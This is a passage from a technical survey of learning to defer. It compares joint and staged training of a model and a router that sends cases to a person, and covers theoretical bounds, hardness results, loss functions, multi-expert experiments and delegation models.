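Okati and colleagues use the same idea in a training procedure. It starts from the standalone model, finds the cases on which the model does best relative to the person, retrains the model on only those cases, and repeats. Under mild conditions, each round improves the team, but the procedure can stop before it finds the best model. In the three-region example, it would begin with rule A and give the right region to the person. Rule A makes no mistakes on the other two regions, so the procedure would keep rule A and never find rule B.

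### Making the value of asking trainable

The second method of Wilder and colleagues keeps the value-of-information rule from the previous section. It uses three small networks, which estimate

- the probability of each correct answer, given the case;
- the probability of each human response, given the case;
- the probability of each correct answer, given the case and the human response.

In the staged version, each network learns its own task separately. A final layer then calibrates each network's probabilities, because the rule compares expected scores, which must be accurate. This training does not depend on which cases will go to the person.

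Joint training needs a slope, and the rule has two steps without a useful one. It picks the decision with the highest expected score, and it compares two totals to decide whether to ask. Wilder and colleagues replace the first step with a weighted average over all possible decisions, where a decision with expected score u gets a weight proportional to eᵘ. They replace the second with

q = e^(score if asking) / (e^(score if asking) + e^(score if not asking))

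The system then blends the third network's prediction with the first network's, using weights q and 1 − q respectively, and adds c · q to the loss of the blend. It uses the gradient of this sum to update all three networks. The calibration layers stay fixed during these updates, and the system refits them at regular intervals to keep the probabilities meaningful.

For example, suppose the first network gives "yes" a probability of 70%, and the third would be 90% sure of one answer or the other after hearing from the person. With a score of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the system using the exact rule compares 0.9 with 0.7 and asks the person if the cost of asking is below 0.2. The smoothed scores are about 0.65 and 0.54, which makes q about 0.53. The smoothing is heavy, so a case that will certainly go to the person still has considerable influence on the first network. Multiplying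 the scores by a constant before taking exponentials would sharpen q, but the published algorithm doesn't do this.

### Galaxies and lymph nodes

The first test used galaxies of five classes from Galaxy Zoo, with 10,000 for training and 4,000 for testing. The networks took as input visual features that earlier researchers had extracted from the images. One volunteer's label served as the human answer, and the consensus of more than 30 volunteers was treated as the correct answer.

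The second used the 127 lymph-node slides, which come from the CAMELYON16 collection. The human answers came from the pathologists who had read the slides under time pressure, and the correct answers came from an expert with unlimited time. A large image network first marked suspicious patches on each slide. The networks under test then took a few features of the resulting map as input, such as the size of the largest suspicious area. For preliminary training, the researchers used another 270 slides that these pathologists had not read.

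The table shows how much lower the value-of-information method's total loss was with joint training than with staged training. Total loss includes a penalty for each question asked, which the researchers varied from 0 to 0.2. A one-layer network has no hidden units, so it can separate cases only with straight boundaries.

| Task | Network | Average reduction in loss | Range over costs |
|---|---|---|---|
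| Galaxy Zoo | One layer | 38.9% | 21.8% to 73.3% |
| Galaxy Zoo | Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 2.1% to 14.0% |
| Galaxy Zoo | Two layers, 100 units | 8.9% | −1.1% to 13.5% |
| CAMELYON16 | One layer | 4.5% | −3.1% to 10.4% |
| CAMELYON16 | Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 0.3% to 2.7% |
| CAMELYON16 | Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 0% to 2.3% |

Wilder and colleagues conclude that joint training matters most when capacity is limited, because a small model has to make some errors and training can determine where they fall. Most of the results fit this conclusion. On the slides, the first method, which learns the router directly, also gained up to 15% with 20 hidden units and nothing with 50. But capacity is one of several influences. On Galaxy Zoo, that method gained more with two layers (29%) than with one (10–15%), and doubling the hidden units from 50 to 100 hardly changed the value-of-information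 result.

All the differences on Galaxy Zoo and for the first method on the slides are statistically significant, but several of the value-of-information differences on the slides are not. Some of the smaller gains may also come from selection, because for each cost the researchers trained several joint models with different weights on errors and questions and reported the one with the lowest total loss. Picking the best of several models can produce a gain of a percent or two by luck if the same cases are used to choose the model and to score it.

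On Galaxy Zoo, the researchers looked at each class separately, for two-layer networks and a cost of 0.1. Over 70% of the galaxies belong to one easy class. The jointly trained system asked about that class less often and about the hard classes more often, which improved the team's results on two of the smaller classes without harming those on the large one. On one of these two, the jointly trained model made more errors than the staged model when each worked alone, but fewer when each worked with a volunteer. The rise in questions was too small to explain this. The model had become worse on galaxies that the volunteers could label and better on the ones it kept.

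### The error tree

The slides show most directly how a model can gain accuracy in one region while losing it in another. In the tenth of the slides that held most of the pathologists' mistakes, joint training cut the model's error from 29% to zero, but the model made more errors where the pathologists were almost perfect. A router can correct those extra errors by asking a pathologist, but this doesn't work where the pathologist is often wrong too. Together, the changes lowered the total loss by about 2%.

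The pattern matches the theory's prediction, but it rests on very few slides. The region that improved had only about 13, so an error rate of 29% is about four slides. A model with a true error rate of 20% would still get 13 slides in a row right about once in 18 attempts. Total loss on this task was around 0.15, and 2% of that is less than half a mistake over the whole collection. A tree fitted to so few mistakes will also tend to make them look more concentrated than they are.

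The tree also comes from a favourable point in the results. It describes two-layer networks with 50 units and equal error costs, where the average gain was 0.03% and the largest was 2.3%. With an average that low, joint training must have made almost no difference at nearly every cost tested. The tree shows how a gain arises when there is one, but gives little indication of how often to expect it.

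### When one kind of error costs more

When Wilder and colleagues counted missed cancers double on the slides, the gains from joint training grew. For the first method with two layers of 50 units, staged and joint training had tied under equal costs, and joint training now lowered the loss by up to 10%. The average gains for the value-of-information method rose less:

| Network | Equal costs | Missed cancers count double |
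|---|---|---|
| One layer | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Two layers, 20 units | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Two layers, 50 units | 0.03% | 1.7% |

They explain that when some errors are worse than others, a model has to choose which errors to avoid, and the right choice depends on what the person will catch. In a hypothetical example, a model gives each slide a suspicion score and can set only one cut-off. Eight slides with small tumours and ten healthy slides with odd-looking tissue all get the same middling score. A low cut-off flags all 18 and causes ten false alarms, while a high one flags none and misses eight cancers. A pathologist would miss one of the eight tumours and raise false alarms on five of the ten healthy slides. The router can tell the two groups apart, and there is no penalty for asking the pathologist.

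When all errors count equally, standalone training picks the high cut-off because it produces eight errors instead of ten. The router sends the tumours to the pathologist, who misses one, so the loss is 1. No other arrangement has a lower loss, so joint training brings no improvement.

If a missed cancer counts double, the high cut-off gives a loss of 16 when the model works alone, so standalone training switches to the low cut-off. The model then catches every tumour but is wrong on all the odd-looking healthy slides. The router does best to send those slides to the pathologist, for a loss of 5. Joint training keeps the high cut-off and leaves the tumours to the pathologist, whose one miss gives a loss of 2. Doubling the weight of a missed cancer made standalone training guard against errors that the pathologist would have prevented anyway.

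With other numbers, doubling a cost can close such a gap instead of opening it. If the pathologist were good at the odd-looking slides and poor at small tumours, the low cut-off would be best for the team both before and after the doubling, and the higher cost would push standalone training towards it. Unequal costs are therefore a reason to try joint training, but they don't guarantee that it will help.

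### Larger models

These experiments used very small networks on features that other programs had extracted. The human answers came from logs, and nobody worked with the resulting systems. A pathologist who receives only selected slides might read them differently from one who reads them all.

Later experiments with larger classifiers mostly support the finding that the gain from joint training shrinks as capacity grows. Charusaie and colleagues trained image networks of increasing size on CIFAR-10, with a simulated expert who was perfect on five of the ten categories and guessed on the others. Joint training was more accurate than staged training, but its lead narrowed as the classifier grew and the router stayed the same size. They also varied how many images had an expert's answer. When few did, staged training was more accurate because it could train the classifier on every image, while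 joint training could use only the images with an answer. Training the classifier on all the images before joint training helped, but this approach still fell behind staged training when expert answers were scarcest.

A large network can still face the trade-off if its builder stops training early. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, to recognise five kinds of everyday object and five breeds of dog. They stopped at about 65% accuracy, close to the human level, so that people would still have something to contribute. One version was trained with more weight on images that people were unsure about, mostly the dogs. Its standalone accuracy was 61.0%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training, but the accuracy of simulated people who used its advice rose from 69.1% to 70.0%. The team therefore gained only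 0.9 points while the model lost 8.9, and the team barely matched the ordinary network working alone. The simulated people could also ignore the advice, which limits how much any change in the model could help them.

Researchers have applied similar ideas to pairs of language models in which a small model passes difficult requests to a larger one. In *Cascade-Aware Training of Language Models*, Wang, Augenstein and colleagues (2024) trained the small model only on tokens that at least one of the two models could already predict. This raised the pair's accuracy on a set of language-understanding tests by about 2 percentage points for the same amount of computation. Unlike the method of Wilder and colleagues, this one keeps the cases that the larger model handles well and drops those that neither model can handle. The small model's own accuracy did not clearly fall, so the gain did not depend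 on sacrificing accuracy on some cases to improve it on others.

*I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the original idea. It fine-tunes an already trained small model with two losses. One raises the model's confidence on examples it gets right, and the other trains it to spread its probability evenly over all the answers on examples it gets wrong, instead of correcting them. The resulting low confidence sends those examples to the larger model. A weight between the two losses sets how far training favours the small model's accuracy over its ability to identify which requests to pass on.

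Language models can also learn to supply information that a person's other sources lack. In *ComplLLM*, Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters to pick out facts from a text. They rewarded each set of facts by its value of information, meaning how much it improved the best possible decision over one based on an existing recommendation alone. In a study with 232 people who judged whether conversations were toxic, accuracy was 49.8% with the recommendation alone and 60.9% when the model's facts were added. With direct predictions from a model trained only to give the right answer, accuracy was 48.2%, even though those predictions contained at least as much information. The study supports training a model to fill its partner's gaps, but it does not test dividing cases between them, because people made every decision.

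Some researchers now advise against specialising the model. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) points out that a specialised fraud-detection model will do badly on the cases it neglected in training if the analysts become unavailable, and cannot give the analysts useful advice on those cases either. Joint training also needs a human answer for every training case. In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) use separate losses to train the model's answers and the estimates of each expert's accuracy, so a case that an expert handles well counts as much as any other in the model's training. This suits a model with spare capacity, but a model without it loses the gain that joint training was meant to provide.

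## How much training for the team can gain, and why it is hard

Joint training can improve on staged training only if the best model for the team differs from the best standalone model. In the three-region example, using the best model for the team instead of the best standalone model lowered team error by 5.5 points. In the galaxy and pathology experiments, the reduction ranged from large to almost nothing. A theorem by Charusaie and colleagues relates the largest possible reduction to the capacity of the model and the router.

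Capacity here means *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. Rules that make one cut on a line have a VC dimension of 2, because a cut can produce any of the four possible labellings of two points, but no single cut can label three points negative, positive, negative.

Let d_model and d_router be the VC dimensions of the model's class and the router's class. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions and assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so only capacity matters. The gap is the team's error after staged training minus its error after joint training:

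1/(d_model + 1) ≤ worst-case gap ≤ d_router/d_model

The gap is worst-case over the data and the person, so it uses the mix of cases, correct answers and human answers that makes staged training compare worst. It is best-case over the classes of rules, so among all pairs of classes with the given dimensions, it uses the pair whose worst gap is smallest. The upper bound therefore holds for at least one pair of classes, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular network.

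For d_model = 3, the construction behind the lower bound has four kinds of case, which make up 26%, 25%, 25% and 24% of the total. The model can get any three kinds right but never all four, and the person is wrong only on the 24% kind. Staged training produces a model that is wrong on the rarest kind, since this maximizes the model's own accuracy. The person is wrong on that kind too, so no router can help, and the team errs on 24% of cases. Joint training produces a model that is wrong on the 26% kind instead, which the person handles correctly, so the team makes no mistakes. As the four shares approach equality, the gap in team error between the two methods approaches 0.25. For d_model = 99, the same construction has 100 kinds of case with about 1% each, and the gap approaches 0.01.

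With d_model = 99 and a router of dimension 2, the upper bound is about 0.02. If the router is as complex as the model, the upper bound is 1 and rules nothing out.

The theorem states the lower bound for every class, but the proof needs a model that can fit any d_model of the d_model + 1 kinds of case. Models with straight boundaries can do this, but a lookup table with d_model adjustable entries and a fixed answer everywhere else cannot. Changing one entry never affects another, so the table has no trade-off between cases and staged training does not reduce its performance.

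When the gap is small, a builder can train the model without knowing how the person performs, but the team may still need the person. Joint training adds nothing when a model already gives the best possible answer from its inputs. Even then, a doctor who has information the model lacks may do better on some cases, and sending those cases to the doctor would reduce the error.

### Cases with and without a human answer

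Joint training can use only cases that have a human answer, while staged training needs human answers only for the router. If a hospital has 100,000 X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis and one radiologist has read 1,000 of them, joint training for a team with that radiologist can use only those 1,000, but staged training can train the model on all 100,000.

The error that comes from limited data shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so a model trained on all 100,000 X-rays would have about a tenth as much of this error as one trained on 1,000. In the bounds that Charusaie and colleagues prove, the part due to the model's complexity depends on the larger set with staged training and on the smaller set with joint training. The router's part depends on the smaller set either way, so both methods still need many human answers. The number needed to bring the team within ε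 of the lowest possible error grows in proportion to log(1/ε)/ε².

The bound for staged training assumes that the model's class contains the best possible rule. If it does, the best standalone model is also a best model for the team, so joint training requires human answers but offers no advantage. A builder with a limited model has to weigh the gain from specialising against the error from training on fewer cases.

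The builder can also choose which cases to show the person. Charusaie and colleagues discard any rule for predicting the person's errors that conflicts with the answers so far, and ask only about cases where the remaining rules give different predictions. Once the remaining rules give the same predictions almost everywhere, those predictions replace human answers on the other cases, so joint training can use all the cases. The number of human answers needed then grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the error. Cutting the error tenfold adds a roughly fixed number of questions, whereas with randomly chosen cases it multiplies the number of questions by more than a hundred.

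This guarantee assumes that some rule in a known class predicts the person's errors perfectly, and that some model and router together make no errors. The first assumption fails for anyone who judges the same case differently on different days.

### Why no fast method always works

Even with plenty of data, finding the best model and router can take too long. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) studies yes-or-no questions where the model and the router are both *half-spaces*, rules that split the feature space with one flat boundary and give one answer on each side. If some half-space classifies all the training cases correctly, linear programming can find one quickly.

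Adding a person makes the problem much harder. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, unless NP = RP, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to find a half-space model and half-space router whose error together with the person is below 50% by any fixed margin, even when some such pair makes no errors with that person. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution is quick to check, and RP contains those that an efficient algorithm can solve using random choices, with a limited chance of missing a "yes". Most computer scientists believe that NP and RP differ.

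The proof starts from a problem that Khot and Saket showed to be hard in 2011. In that problem, the correct answer is yes exactly when two unknown half-spaces, g₁ and g₂, both give yes, and the task is to find two half-spaces that reproduce the answers. Mozannar and colleagues turn this into a team problem by adding a person who always answers no. They use g₁ as the model, and the router sends a case to the person whenever g₂ gives no.

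| g₂ | g₁ | Who decides | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Person | No |
| Yes | No | Model | No |
| Yes | Yes | Model | Yes |

The team outputs yes only when the input lies in both half-spaces. Any model and router can also be translated back into two half-spaces with the same error, so a fast method for training the team would solve the older problem too.

This is a worst-case result, so particular datasets may be much easier. It also applies only to methods that must return half-spaces. The problem stays hard when the best pair makes a few errors, but that would be true even without the person, because finding a single good half-space is hard when the data contain noise.

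Half-spaces matter in practice because builders often retrain only the last layer of a pretrained network, which is a linear rule. They may also have too few human answers to train anything larger.

### Solving small problems exactly

Mozannar and colleagues also give a method that finds the pair with the lowest training error, if it has enough time. It is a *mixed-integer linear program*, in which the goal and the constraints are all linear but some variables can take only whole values. For each training case i,

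- rᵢ is 1 if the router sends the case to the person and 0 otherwise;
- tᵢ is 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 otherwise;
- hᵢ is 1 if the person's recorded answer is wrong and 0 otherwise;
- φᵢ is the error that the team makes through the model.

The program minimises

Σ (φᵢ + rᵢhᵢ), subject to φᵢ ≥ tᵢ − rᵢ and φᵢ ≥ 0

φᵢ must be at least 1 if the model keeps a case and gets it wrong, but it can be 0 if the person takes the case, whatever the model would have answered. These constraints replace the nonlinear product (1 − rᵢ)tᵢ. Other linear constraints tie rᵢ and tᵢ to the positions of the two boundaries. Limiting the share of cases sent to people takes one extra constraint, as does requiring equal error rates across two groups.

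A thousand training cases give 2,000 variables that can only be 0 or 1. Commercial solvers can handle moderately large problems of this kind, but running time rises with the number of cases. On synthetic data with 1,000 training cases and some noise, the lowest achievable error on new cases was 7.5%. The program reached 11.2%, and the best earlier training method reached 21.4%. The program did not reach 7.5% because the best pair on 1,000 training cases is not necessarily the best on new ones.

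### Losses for larger problems

For larger problems, builders minimise a smooth loss instead of the team's error. A loss is consistent if minimising it also minimises the team's error. That guarantee applies when training can choose among all possible rules, but a limited-capacity model can't represent them all. A second property, *realizable consistency*, covers limited models. A loss has this property if, whenever some model and router in the chosen classes make no errors as a team, minimising the loss finds such a pair.

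Madras and colleagues' 2018 loss is a weighted sum of the model's loss and the person's, like the team objective with a fractional q described earlier. It has the second property but not the first, and is often hard to minimise in practice.

The loss that Mozannar and Sontag introduced in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) treats asking the person as one more possible answer. The network gives a probability q to every answer and to asking, and these add up to one. For a case with correct answer y, the loss is

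−log q(y) − [person is right] · log q(ask)

where the bracket is 1 if the person is right and 0 otherwise. This extra-answer loss is consistent. However, when the person is right, it still penalises the model for not fitting the case, even if the system is going to ask.

Mozannar and colleagues show the harm with four regions that hold 37.5%, 25%, 12.5% and 25% of the cases. The correct answers are 0, 1, 0 and 2, respectively, and the person is right only in the first region. The model can link each answer to just one region. One pair makes no errors by leaving the first region to the person and using answer 0 for the third. But a pair that uses answer 0 for the larger first region and guesses in the third has a lower extra-answer loss.

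They propose a replacement loss that puts both probabilities inside one logarithm:

−2 log₂( q(y) + [person is right] · q(ask) )

If the person is right, either fitting the case or asking is enough to reduce this loss. The table shows the difference when the network gives a score of 3 to each linked choice and 0 to the others. It lists what the first and third regions add to the average loss, since the other two regions add the same amount for both pairs.

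| Loss | Pair with no errors | Pair that guesses in the third region |
|---|---|---|
| Extra-answer loss | 1.25 | 0.73 |
| Replacement loss | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The replacement loss has realizable consistency for many kinds of model, including linear ones. But it is not convex, so training can get stuck before it reaches the minimum. The hardness theorem rules out a convex loss with the same guarantee for half-spaces, because an efficient method could minimise such a loss. In the linear tests, ordinary gradient training still reached zero training error. Mozannar and colleagues could not establish whether their loss is also consistent, and left open the problem of finding a loss with both properties. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) solved that problem.

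The alternating method of Okati and colleagues trains the model with its ordinary loss, but only on the cases it currently keeps. If that loss is convex in the model's parameters, the team loss that the method reaches is within a fixed bound of the best possible. This bound grows as 1/(1 − b)², where b is the largest share of cases that people may take, so it is 25 times as large at b = 0.9 as at b = 0.5. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so for them the method is guaranteed only to reach a point that small changes can't improve.

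In a synthetic test, Okati and colleagues fitted a one-parameter curve to data that it could not match everywhere. The average squared error was 0.0053 for the model alone, 0.0020 when they added the best router for it, and 0.0009 after they trained the model and router in alternation. When they combined the retrained model with the old router, the error was 0.0031, higher than the 0.0020 that router had achieved with the original model.

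Mozannar and colleagues compared these methods on synthetic data that a linear pair can classify perfectly, and on CIFAR-10 images with a simulated expert who knows five of the ten categories and guesses on the rest. The guarantees in the two guarantee columns apply when training reaches the minimum of its loss.

| Method | Best team guaranteed with unlimited capacity and data | Error-free limited pair guaranteed if one exists | Accuracy, synthetic data | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
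|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged training | Yes | No | 91.8% | 62.1% |
| Weighted sum (2018) | No | Yes | 99.2% | 55.0% |
| Extra-answer loss (2020) | Yes | No | 89.1% | 78.5% |
| Alternating training (2021) | No | No | 87.0% | 74.9% |
| Replacement loss (2023) | Not proved | Yes | 97.9% | 79.5% |

On the synthetic data, the two losses with the second guarantee were far more accurate than the others. On the images, the weighted sum did worst, which fits its reputation for being hard to minimise. The comparison disadvantages alternating training, because that method needs an estimate of how often people err on each case and the benchmark provided only one human answer per case.

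The figures for the replacement loss come from a version that adds some of the ordinary training loss over all cases. This lets the model also learn from cases the person will take, which helps when data are scarce, but this version no longer has the guarantee.

### When joint training weakens the model

Some joint losses make the model worse even on the cases it keeps. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) traces this *underfitting* to the targets the losses set for the model's probabilities. Earlier researchers had found that, with one expert, underfitting appears when asking has a cost. Charusaie and colleagues' general form of the extra-answer loss shows why, because it weights each option by the highest cost among all options minus that option's own cost.

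Suppose there are 1,000 possible answers, the penalty for a mistake is 1, and asking the person adds 0.1. When the person is wrong, asking has a penalty of 1.1, the highest of any option. The correct answer then gets a weight of 1.1 and each of the 999 wrong answers gets 0.1, for a total of 101. Training therefore pushes the model to give the correct answer a probability of only 1.1%, and each wrong answer 0.1%. The correct answer still ranks first, so the loss can be consistent, but a small estimation error can change the order.

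With several experts, the problem appears even when asking an expert carries no penalty. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) adds one term per expert to the extra-answer loss. Liu and colleagues show that this divides the model's target probabilities by one plus the sum of the experts' accuracies. If two answers have true probabilities of 60% and 30%, and 20 experts are each right 80% of the time, the divisor is 17 and the targets are 3.5% and 1.8%.

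In an experiment on ImageNet photographs, Liu and colleagues simulated experts who each specialised in different dog breeds. The team's error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% when the number of experts went from 4 to 20, although the extra experts should have helped. The model answered about 89% of the images itself throughout, so most of the increase came from its own answers. With real annotators on the Chaoyang medical images, going from two experts to eight raised the error from 1.3% to 3.4%.

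Their remedy, PiCCE, rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score on each training case. The team's error on the dog images then stayed between 41% and just over 42%. But the same update lowers the scores of all the other experts who were right. Montreuil and colleagues point out that this can let an expert keep a small early lead while a rare specialist never gets chosen. In their synthetic test, PiCCE never picked the specialist on cases that both the specialist and another expert got right. Their method, which trains the model and the estimates of each expert's accuracy with separate losses, picked the specialist in 99.4% of those cases.

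They also trained on CIFAR-10 with growing groups of simulated experts whose skills largely overlapped. The table shows the team's accuracy.

| Training method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Extra-answer loss | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Separate losses | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |

With 32 experts and the extra-answer loss, the model would still have been right on 87.2% of the images if it had decided them all, so most of the drop in accuracy in this experiment came from poor routing rather than a weaker model. Even the best method improved on the model alone by only about one point.

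### Fitting a router afterwards

A builder can avoid these effects on the model by training it first and leaving it unchanged. This may also be the only choice for an organisation that uses another company's model and cannot retrain it.

Montreuil and colleagues tested the order of training on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. When the model and the expert estimates used separate networks, fitting the estimates afterwards changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Their loss is a sum of two parts that share no parameters, so training can minimise them in either order. Sharing one network raised accuracy from about 95.5% to 95.9%, because the two tasks could use the same features. An older method of fitting a router afterwards reached only 90% to 91%, so the choice of loss mattered more than the order of training.

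This test cannot show what specialising would gain, because separate losses do not let the model specialise. The benchmark by Mozannar and colleagues gives a more direct comparison, because its joint losses let the model specialise. Eight of its tasks, including photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, used pretrained networks or features from them. On these eight, the replacement loss beat staged training by 0.4 points on average, with differences ranging from −0.3 to +1.2. On CIFAR-10, with a small network trained from scratch, the difference was 17.4 points. Sending the model's least confident cases to the person did best on four of the eight pretrained tasks. Three of those four used only about 240 test images per split, so differences of a point or less there mean little.

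The pattern fits the theorem's prediction that joint training matters less as capacity grows, though pretrained networks have also seen more data than small ones. Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying staged training first and using their replacement loss when the model is small. The networks in these tests are much smaller than current language models, so it is uncertain how large the gap is for those models.

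Language models produce an answer one token at a time, so work can also be divided within a single answer. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) gives a consistent loss for a router that decides at each token whether to defer. Training averages the loss over the positions in the answer, so the model can keep the parts it handles well and defer the rest.

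## When the person chooses whether to rely on the model

In many workplaces, a program offers an answer or offers to take over, and a doctor, loan officer or driver, rather than a router, decides whether to use it. The model helps only on the cases where people rely on it, so a builder who wants a good team has to predict when people will rely on it as well as when they will make mistakes.

### Accepting an answer or redoing it

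*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) studies a simple form of this choice. A model shows its answer and its confidence, which is the probability it gives to that answer. The person either accepts the answer without further thought or ignores it and does the task themselves. A correct decision scores 1 and a mistake subtracts β. Doing the task subtracts λ for the effort, and the person gets each case right with probability a.

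If the model is right with probability p, the person expects to earn p − (1 − p)β by accepting and a − (1 − a)β − λ by redoing the task. Accepting is at least as good when

(1 + β)p − β ≥ (1 + β)a − β − λ

Adding β to both sides and dividing by 1 + β gives a threshold for the model's confidence:

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β)

For a person who never errs (a = 1), with λ = 0.5 and β = 1, the threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. At that confidence, accepting the answer and redoing the task have the same expected payoff, since 0.75 − 0.25 and 1 − 0.5 both equal 0.5. Even a perfect worker should therefore accept an answer that has a one-in-five chance of being wrong, because the effort of redoing the task outweighs the risk of a mistake. If the penalty for a mistake, β, is 5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to about 0.92. If β stays at 1 but the person is right only 80% of the time, the threshold falls to 0.55.

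The model's accuracy affects the team's earnings only above the threshold, because below it the person discards the model's answer. In a hypothetical example with the same costs, model A has calibrated confidence of 90% on 40 cases and 70% on the other 60. It would get 78 of the 100 cases right alone, and with the person the team earns 40 × 0.8 + 60 × 0.5 = 62. Model B has calibrated confidence of 90% on 60 cases and guesses on the other 40, with a 50% chance of being right. It would get 74 right alone, but with the person the team earns 60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5 = 68.

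Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected utility, meaning its expected earnings after costs. They had to start from the most accurate model, because a model that starts with low confidence in every prediction is below the threshold, where small changes to the model don't affect expected utility and so training can't improve it. They used two synthetic and four real datasets, each with a linear model and a small neural network. In these 12 tests, accuracy fell in 11 and expected utility rose in 10, but utility measured on the actual outcomes fell in nine. The table shows the linear models before and after retraining.

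| Data | Accuracy | Expected utility | Utility on actual outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, separate clusters of cases | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Synthetic, two crescents | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| Deaths in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
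| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |

(The paper's prose gives 0.606 as the new expected utility in the first row, but three of its tables put the gain at 0.102, which makes 0.626.)

The two measures differ because expected utility uses the model's own probabilities in place of what happened. With β = 1, an accepted answer with confidence p scores 2p − 1 if it is right and 1 − 2p if it is wrong. If accepted answers are right 80% of the time, they score 0.36 on average when the model reports 80% confidence and 0.59 when it reports 99%. The team's actual average utility from these answers is 0.6 in both cases. Training can therefore raise expected utility by making the model overconfident, which also misleads a person who uses its confidence to decide what to check.

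In the last two rows, the retrained models ended at exactly 0.5, which is what the person earns alone. On the FICO data, the retrained model had learned to give low-confidence predictions for every case, so the person would redo them all. The original model had been more useful, measured by actual outcomes.

The researchers also cut each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the linear model with the best actual outcomes. On new data, that model beat the most accurate model in four of the six datasets. So in these tests the most accurate model was not always the best teammate, but the training method often failed to find the better ones. No people took part, and the simulated person was equally accurate on every case and always believed the model's confidence.

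### Handing over whole kinds of case

In delegation, the person must decide whether to rely on the machine before seeing any answer. Greenwood and colleagues assume that people decide by category, where a category is all the cases that look the same to them. The person delegates a category if the machine does better on it, on average, than they do. The machine then sorts those cases by its own features, which may be quite different from the ones the person uses.

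One example is an agent that books flights. Its designer first trains it for every kind of trip, then finds that people never use it for business travel, where the right choice depends on the employer's rules and hardly at all on market data. If the designer drops business trips from the training data, the agent can get better at booking the personal trips that people do hand over.

The numbers below come from a worked example in the paper that shows how large the gain can be. The labels are added here for illustration. Each entry is how many days before departure it is best to book. The traveller knows only the kind of trip, and the agent knows only the state of the market. All 16 combinations are equally likely, and the loss is the squared error in days.

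| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend trip | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Family visit | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Business trip | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Holiday | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

The traveller's best guess is the average of a row, which gives a loss of 272 on each kind of personal trip and zero on business trips. An agent trained on all the data uses the column averages, 14, 12, 40 and 10. Its loss is between 70 and 78 on personal trips and 590 on business trips. The traveller therefore delegates only the personal trips to the agent, and the team's average loss is 54.5.

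An agent trained only on personal trips uses 5.3, 2.7, 40 and 0. The traveller hands over the same trips as before, but the team's loss falls to 5.3. If this agent had to book every trip, its loss would be about 268, compared with 202 for the agent trained on all trips.

Designing the best delegate only requires finding the best set of categories for it to serve, because the best action for each set is an average over the cases in it. But the number of possible sets doubles with every category. If a traveller distinguishes 20 kinds of trip, there are more than a million possible sets. Greenwood and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm always finds the best set unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Efficient methods exist for some special cases. One is when the person or the machine sees only a few features that the other doesn't. Another is when the person and the machine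 see independent sets of features, and the best action is the sum of a part that depends on what the person sees and a part that depends on what the machine sees.

### Why retraining on the handed-over cases can stall

A designer could skip this search by releasing an agent, watching which cases people hand over to it, retraining it on those cases and repeating. No round makes the team worse, since retraining improves the agent on the cases it gets, and people change what they hand over only when that helps. The process must eventually stop, but it can stop before the team performs as well as it could.

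For example, a traveller might book weekend trips and holidays in a quiet or busy market. The best time to book a weekend trip is 0 days ahead in a quiet market and 10 days ahead in a busy one. For a holiday, it is 0 and 22 days ahead. An agent trained on both kinds of trip books 0 days ahead in a quiet market and 16 in a busy one, which gives a loss of 18 on each kind. The traveller alone would have a loss of 25 on weekend trips and 121 on holidays, so the traveller delegates both kinds to the agent, and retraining it on those trips changes nothing.

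An agent trained only on holidays would book them perfectly. It would be worse than the traveller at weekend trips, so the traveller would book those, and the average loss would be 12.5 instead of 18. The designer never finds this agent, because people keep handing weekend trips to the current one and the designer keeps retraining it to fit them. To reach the better arrangement, the designer would first have to make the current agent worse at weekend trips while people still use it for them. A company that wants people to use its agent as much as possible would also prefer the agent that books weekend trips, despite its higher average loss.

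If holidays in a busy market needed 110 days instead of 22, the agent trained on everything would give a team loss of 637.5, while the holiday specialist would still give 12.5. The gap grows without limit as the 110 increases, so the best delegate can be arbitrarily better than the best standalone model. In this version, retraining works after one round, because the general agent is so bad at weekend trips that people already book those themselves.

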